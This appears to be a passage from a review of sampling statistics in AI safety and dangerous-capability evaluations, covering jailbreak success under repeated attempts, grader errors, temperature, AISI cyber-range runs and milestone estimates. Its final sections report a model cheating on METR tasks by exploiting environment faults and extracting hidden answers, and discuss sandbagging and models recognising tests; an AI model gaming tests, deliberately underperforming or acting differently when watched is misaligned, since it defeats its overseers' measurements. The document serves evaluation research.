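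With so many attempts per request, the grader needs a very low false positive rate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still seem to have given one on 63% of the requests. A single flagged answer in 10,000 is therefore weak evidence until someone reads it. The same error would have much less effect on the average rate of harmful answers, raising it by only 0.0001.

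In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two graders on repeated answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests at temperature 0.8, keeping the wording of the requests unchanged. The first grader counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a language model that checked whether the answer refused and rated how specific and convincing it was. With one answer per request, both graders gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, the rate was 100% under the phrase list and 50% under the language model.

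Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. A test with one answer per request can easily miss a grader's tendency to flag harmless answers like these. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, it has a 22% chance of flagging none in a test of 50 requests with one answer each, but with 100 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for about 95% of the requests.

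### Three attempts compared with a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a few attempts with many on the same safety prompts. The main experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, as a typical benchmark might require. It then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

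A second paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), describes the same design but with about 225 prompts. Both papers report the same results from a preliminary test of Gemma, in which the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. They are best read as two accounts of one project rather than as independent evidence.

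All four models had fewer failure-free prompts after 100 attempts than after three, as expected if some prompts fail only occasionally. At temperature 0, the occasional failures presumably come from the same small variations in serving that affect greedy answers to ordinary questions.

The second paper goes further and claims that trying each prompt only a few times systematically underestimates the risk. A few attempts do undercount the prompts that can fail, but even three attempts per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, though a less precise one than more attempts would give.

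The strongest-looking evidence for the claim compares a three-attempt test with a 100-attempt test, but something besides the number of attempts must have differed between them, either in the scoring or in the data. Over three attempts, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, but their failure rates over 100 attempts were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater gives a safe answer 1 point, an answer without a clear refusal half a point, and a harmful or incoherent answer none. Under that scoring, the answers from the 100 attempts would average 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B. Those averages are 0.10 and 0.07 below the three-attempt scores. Chance errors in a three-attempt average over 90 prompts would typically be below 0.02, which is too small to explain either gap.

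### What it means for an estimate to settle

Broadwater reports that estimates of the failure rate stabilised at roughly 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. This finding is based on curves from the preliminary test that average over many prompts. An average can be steady while the rates for individual prompts remain very uncertain.

Suppose 90 prompts each have a failure rate of 0.08. With 20 attempts per prompt, the standard error of the average failure rate is 0.006, but the standard error for any one prompt is 0.061, nearly as large as the rate itself. A prompt with no failures in 20 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.14. The main experiment made 20 attempts per prompt at temperature 0.8, so its results at that temperature are weak evidence about which individual prompts are safe.

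According to the second paper, the failure rates of most individual prompts also settled after 20 to 50 attempts. However, a running frequency always flattens as attempts accumulate. After 50 attempts, the next one can change it by at most 0.02, whatever the true rate is. A prompt with a rate of 0.01 has a 61% chance of no failures in 50 attempts, in which case its curve would stay at zero. Fifty attempts are enough to distinguish a prompt that fails half the time from one that fails a tenth of the time, but not a rate of 0.01 from 0.001.

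"Settled" here therefore means that the average is steady, not that the rate for each prompt is precise. Broadwater uses this average to predict how many failures a deployed model would produce, multiplying it by the number of queries to get about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. The prediction holds only if users send nothing but these 90 prompts or equally provocative ones. Most real queries are harmless, so ordinary use would presumably produce far fewer failures.

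### What counts as a failure

The prediction also depends on the definition of failure. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, counted any answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it contained an explicit refusal, even if the answer was safe or purely academic. Broadwater shows how much this matters by calculating the rates at temperature 0 under three definitions.

| Answers counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
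|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse under every definition, but the size of the gap varies more than fourfold. The definition also affects how to interpret the effect of temperature. Under the broadest definition, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models changed little. But only 1.7% of its answers at temperature 0 were harmful or lacked a clear refusal, so at least three of the five percentage points must come from fewer incoherent answers. The drop is therefore poor evidence that a higher temperature made the model less willing to help with harmful requests.

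*The Instability of Safety* reports a separate test of temperature on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures, and a grader labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label rose from 5–12% at temperature 0, depending on the model, to 13–24% at temperature 1.0. But the average rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, which may partly be because the answers were less coherent. Llama 2 13B Chat also gave more varied answers to individual prompts without a higher average.

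Some of the mixed labels came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even when all five answers to a prompt at temperature 0 were identical, Haiku gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. *The Instability of Safety* also compares Haiku with a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, on about 35,000 answers from those two models. The graders agreed on 89% of the labels, but Haiku labelled 2,915 answers as full compliance and Llama 3.1 70B only 1,955. Changing the grader alone would therefore change the measured rate of full compliance by a third or more.

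Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each model. A comparison of temperatures would also need to report them separately for each temperature, because a grader that mistakes incoherent text for compliance could make a model seem to comply more often as the temperature rises.

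## Success rates in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The results can influence whether a developer releases a model and who gets access to it. A single attempt can use tens of millions of tokens, so evaluators often have only five or ten attempts per item. But the items that matter most may be ones the model rarely solves, and a few attempts are least informative for those items.

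### Temperature in a joint cybersecurity exercise

Few evaluators have varied temperature in this kind of test. One exception is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI systems. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's exercise, which included participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office.

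The testers ran two open models, labelled E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks, where a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 tasks from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The baseline temperature was 0.7, and they also tried 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15. Each model made ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

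Model E had its highest average success rates at temperatures around 0.85 and 1.0, and Model F had its highest at 0.55. Only Model E's results clearly show an effect of temperature. Its average score on Intercode was about 39% lower at 1.15 than at 0.55. From a starting rate of 50%, that would be a drop of almost 20 percentage points, while the standard error of a difference between two averages of 790 attempts is at most 2.5 points. Model E's performance also fell significantly as temperature rose in a hierarchical statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and benchmarks.

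The same analysis found no effect of temperature on Model F, so its best result, at a temperature of 0.55, could easily be due to chance. Model E's best temperature is also uncertain. Seah and colleagues say it did best around 0.85 and 1.0, but also that its performance declined above 0.85, and a gap of a few points between neighbouring temperatures could be noise.

The two models also had different truncation settings. Model E had a top-p of 1 and no top-k limit, while Model F had a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Seah and colleagues suggest that these cutoffs made Model F less sensitive to temperature. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so running Model E with Model F's cutoffs would be a much better test than comparing the two models.

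The published results can't show whether the tasks kept their order of difficulty when the temperature changed. The only scores for individual tasks at two temperatures are in a chart of Model E on Intercode, at 0.55 and 1.15. Ten attempts per task are also too few to detect most changes in a single task. A task would have to go from 8 successes to 2 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and among 79 tasks, even a change that large might occur by chance. A table of the success counts would still let other researchers calculate a rank correlation and correct it for noise.

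Many tasks had intermediate success rates. Model E passed some attempts and failed others on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F did so on 45. Seah and colleagues found that making ten attempts instead of five barely reduced the uncertainty in the average success rate, though the extra attempts still help estimate the rates for individual tasks.

Some tasks may have looked hard because the test environment was faulty. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts found internet-access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks with average success rates below 50%, but in very few of the easier ones. This may be because models try the internet more often when they are stuck. But if a task needs a file the model can't download, more attempts will only produce the same misleading success rate of zero.

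### Ten runs of a network attack

AISI's The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

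The success rate appears to have doubled between checkpoints, from 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10, but these counts are weak evidence of an improvement. The 95% Wilson intervals, which remain usable for small samples, run from 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the second. If both checkpoints had the same true rate, the nine successes would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

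AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It finished 3 of 10 runs of a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete. But if the earlier checkpoint also had ten runs, chance alone would split three successes 3 to 0, in one direction or the other, about 21% of the time.

The number of completed steps gives more information per run than a pass or fail. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But an average of 22 could come from runs that all stop near step 22, or from a mixture of complete attacks and early failures, so evaluators need both the average and the pass rate.

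The success rate also depends heavily on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. Mythos Preview's observed rate would therefore probably have been zero at a limit of 10 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that progress on AISI's simulations rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used, with no sign of levelling off.

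Removing a token limit can also raise a single item's success rate to 1. Six tasks in a separate AISI cybersecurity set would take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved only five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but solved all six on every attempt without the limit.

### What developers disclose

AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview give the number of runs and the token budgets but not the temperature. Other publications often report less. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources, including system cards (developers' documents describing a model's tests and risks), that reported results on five public benchmarks. Of these sources, 69% didn't give a token budget and 56% didn't give the number of independent runs per task.

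Disclosure varies even between system cards. For the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 states that the model had five runs per task and one submission per run. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives neither number for that benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues covered benchmarks that test general skills and did not count how many sources gave a temperature, so their figures can't show how well developers document dangerous-capability tests.

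### When every run fails

If a model's true success rate on an attack is 2%, all ten runs in an evaluation will fail 82% of the time, because $0.98^{10}=0.82$. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once 87% of the time, because $1-0.98^{100}=0.87$.

| True success rate | Chance that ten test runs all fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
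| 0.1% | 99% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 39% |
| 2% | 82% | 87% |
| 5% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 35% | More than 99.9% |

Ten failures in ten attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below 26%. To show that 100 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing at least one success, an evaluator would have to rule out success rates above 0.05%, which would take about 5,800 failures in a row. At 100 million tokens per run, the evaluation would use about 580 billion tokens on one item.

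The calculation for the attacker assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model can always break into 2% of networks and never into the others. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen network would then have only a 2% chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen networks would still have an 87% chance. Spreading attempts across networks helps only an attacker who doesn't care which network they break into.

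Attempts can also become more successful as an attacker learns from failures, but defenders may notice the first attempt and block the rest. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so their success rates can't show how repeated attacks would go on a well-defended network.

### Estimating rare successes from milestones

When a complete success is too rare to observe, evaluators can break a task into milestones. They prepare a starting point just before each milestone and measure how often the model passes it from there. If the task has $k$ milestones and $p_i$ is the probability of passing milestone $i$ after reaching it, the success rate for the whole task is

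$$s = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

If a model passes each of a task's four milestones 10% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.01% of the time. An evaluator would need 10,000 complete runs to expect one success, but only ten runs at a single milestone to expect one success there.

Phuong and colleagues introduced this method for dangerous-capability tests in 2024. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues re-examined one of their results. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra had both failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues' Bayesian model gave a 97.5% probability that the success rate for the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Without milestones, ten failures on the whole task would only give an upper bound of 31%, at 97.5% confidence.

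These models are now old, but the problem identified in the reanalysis still applies. A low success rate in one complete run doesn't determine the risk from many attempts, because the risk also depends on how much progress the model keeps after a failure. Suppose a task has $k$ milestones, and the model has the same small success rate $p$ at each one and makes $B$ attempts at individual milestones in total. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs $k$ successes in a row. Such a streak could begin at about $B$ points, so the chance of completing the task is about $Bp^k$.

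If the model keeps its progress, it only needs $k$ successes anywhere among the $B$ attempts. There are about $B^k/k!$ ways to choose which attempts those are, so the chance of success is about $(Bp)^k/k!$. These approximations hold when the resulting probabilities are small.

Given the 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many milestone attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure erased all progress, but only 10 if the model kept its progress. After 40 failures, the success rate per milestone could still plausibly be as high as 8.8%. At that rate, a model that kept its progress would have about a 98% chance of completing the task within 100 milestone attempts. An attacker who keeps stolen passwords or access to a machine between attempts is closer to the model that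 keeps its progress.

The estimates also depend on whether the prepared starting points resemble the ones the model would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, reported in 2024 that milestone estimates can be lower than the success rates of complete runs. One possible reason is that a model finds a route that skips some milestones.

Multiplying the rates can also give far too low an estimate when successes at different milestones share a cause. For example, suppose a model understands the target system in 10% of its runs, passes all four milestones in those runs, and fails them all otherwise. Measuring each milestone in separate fresh runs would give a success rate of 10% for each, so the product would be 0.01%, even though the true rate for the whole task is 10%.

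Evaluators can also have an expert help at difficult steps by picking the most promising of several continuations the model proposes. Phuong and colleagues measured this help in bits. In a simple version of this measure, choosing one of $N$ equally likely continuations gives $\log_2 N$ bits, so four choices, each among eight continuations, give 12 bits in total. The chance that the model would make the same four choices unaided is roughly $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 4,096.

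This estimate is too low if other choices would also have worked. If two of the eight continuations were good at every step, the model's chance would be 1 in 256. The estimate can also be too high if a good continuation appears much less often than once in eight samples and the expert was lucky to see it.

### When scoring matters more than sampling error

Scoring rules affect capability tests as much as they affect tests of harmful answers. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task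 didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. Counting them as successes multiplied the estimate by at least 24, while the upper end of the interval under the usual rule is only eight times the lower end. The uncertainty about how to score the attempts was therefore much larger than the sampling error under the usual rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

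Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an item, solving it without cheating in three, cheating in five and failing in the other two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves three successes in five, or 60%. More attempts would make each estimate more precise without showing which one to use.

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what the model can do honestly, since it might have solved the item without cheating. If the model had been unable to cheat, its success rate on those ten attempts would have been between 30% and 80%. Removing the cheating attempts biases the estimate if the model cheats more on difficult problems. It can also leave no data about an item, as happened with several of METR's informative long tasks.

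How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program, but finding the flaw that exposed the answer may be evidence of hacking ability. An evaluator could report legitimate successes and cheating separately. METR also notes that the wording of the task and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a success rate under one set of instructions may not carry over to another.

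### Which success rate a judgement needs

Evaluators can ask three questions about a dangerous capability, and each needs a different success rate. A developer needs the rate under deployment settings to forecast how often its deployed model will cause a particular kind of harm. That rate should be measured with the model's usual temperature, tools, token limits, refusals and safety filters, since they all affect what happens in use. The prompts should also resemble users' actual requests.

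To find out whether a model has a dangerous capability at all, an evaluator needs the highest success rate that reasonable effort can produce. This effort, called elicitation, includes trying better prompts, tools and decoding settings, giving the model more tokens, and removing refusals that would prevent it from trying. The highest rate found is only a lower bound on what the model can achieve, because someone else may find a better setup.

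If the question is what a determined attacker could achieve, the evaluator has to consider repeated attempts as well. The attacker may be able to choose between one long attempt and many short ones. With a total budget of $T$ tokens and $b$ tokens per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-s(b))^{T/b}$$

where $s(b)$ is the success rate of an independent attempt with $b$ tokens. On The Last Ones, ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail, because no tested model finished with a budget below 30 million. One run of 100 million tokens uses the same total and succeeded about 30% of the time for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Putting the success rate of short runs into the formula for repeated attempts would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

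On other tasks, several shorter attempts are better. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the share solved rose from 42% to 61% on average across models. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share rose only from 67% to 70%. For three recent models, splitting the budget lowered the score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

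An attacker also has to recognise a successful attempt. This is usually easy when breaking into a network, because the attacker either gets access or doesn't. It may be much harder with instructions for making a weapon, where one correct answer among 99 plausible but wrong ones could be of little use to a novice. Unless the attacker has a practical way to check the answers, the chance of at least one success is an upper limit on what they gain from repetition.

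Feedback can raise the success rate within one attempt too. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam and sometimes told them whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. An evaluation of an attack should therefore give the model the feedback a real attacker would have.

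### Standard settings and tuned settings

The main argument for standard settings is that they make results comparable. AISI limits runs on its shorter cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens to track progress from one model to the next. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate the models' time horizons.

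Standard settings also prevent evaluators from giving some models more help than others. If a team spends a month improving the prompts and tools for one model and a day on another, the difference in success rates will partly reflect the team's effort. Other researchers can also repeat measurements made with standard settings.

Even so, the same settings may suit some models better than others. In the joint exercise, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts at temperature 1.0, compared with 56.5% for Model F. Model E's score at 1.15 was 39% lower than at 0.55, which probably puts it at about 41% or less. Since Model F was much less sensitive to temperature, it may well have outscored Model E at 1.15. A comparison at that temperature would give a misleading picture of which model was more capable, even though both used the same setting.

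AISI finds that recent models benefit especially from large token budgets, so a low limit can also hide some of the improvement between model generations. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the company Irregular conclude that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

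The stronger argument for tuning the settings is that an attacker has no reason to use an evaluator's standard temperature or to stop after 2.5 million tokens. If better settings raise the success rate from 1% to 20%, reporting only the 1% could lead a developer to release a model without suitable safeguards.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a simple mathematical model of this risk. They treat danger as a single scale and estimate a model's level from the most dangerous task it succeeds at in testing. If $y$ is its true level, $\hat y$ is the estimate and $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$, the chance that the estimate is no higher than $x$ is

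$$P(\hat y \le x)=\exp\left(-\int_x^y r(u)\,du\right)$$

When the sensitivity $r$ is constant and the true level is far above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is too low by $1/r$ on average. Doubling the sensitivity, for example through better elicitation, would halve the expected underestimate. The model assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, but cheating or a faulty grader can let it pass them and make the estimate too high.

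Tuning decoding settings can also exaggerate a success rate, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The highest observed rate averages 68% when an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of five temperatures and the true rate is 50% at all of them. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best setting from one set of attempts and estimating its success rate from new attempts.

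It makes sense to test models at both standard and tuned settings. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of token budgets and reporting a curve rather than a single score. Evaluators could treat temperature similarly, using one standard value to check whether models change over time and searching separately for the best value. The tuned results would give a better idea of what an attacker could do with the models.

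### Refusals, deliberate failures and recognising a test

Repeated sampling estimates how often a model succeeds in the test. It can only estimate what the model is able to do if the model tries, and tries in the same way as it would elsewhere. Refusals are the simplest exception. If a model refuses a share $r$ of its attempts and succeeds in a share $c$ of the others, its observed success rate is on average

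$$s=(1-r)c$$

A model that refuses 90% of the time but succeeds in half of its remaining attempts has a 5% success rate, the same as a model that always tries and fails 95% of the time. The first is much more dangerous in the hands of someone who can get around its refusals. Evaluators can distinguish the two by reading the transcripts or testing a version that doesn't refuse. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it calls "railfree", which presumably had fewer of the usual restrictions.

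Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to identify because a model can appear to try and then make a mistake on purpose. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, though it had no evidence at the time that they did it unprompted. If a model deliberately fails every attempt, its success rate is zero however many times the evaluator repeats the test. The usual upper bound after a series of failures would then be correct for the model's success rate in that test, but it would not limit how often the model could succeed if it tried.

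A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This makes it less safe to assume that the model would behave the same way in deployment, though it doesn't prove that the model lowered its own scores.

Checking whether a success rate is repeatable won't reveal that a model is deliberately failing some attempts. Suppose a model recognises the test in 95% of its attempts and deliberately fails those, but succeeds in 60% of the rest. Its observed success rate is 3%. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes follows the same binomial distribution as it would for a model that always tried and had a true rate of 3%. Ten thousand attempts would give a precise estimate of 3% in both cases.

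Evaluators need evidence beyond the success counts to tell these cases apart. They can make the test more realistic, remove clues that it is a test, and check whether the success rate changes. They can also read the model's reasoning, which METR was able to do for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoided training the model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so finding no suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than finding some.
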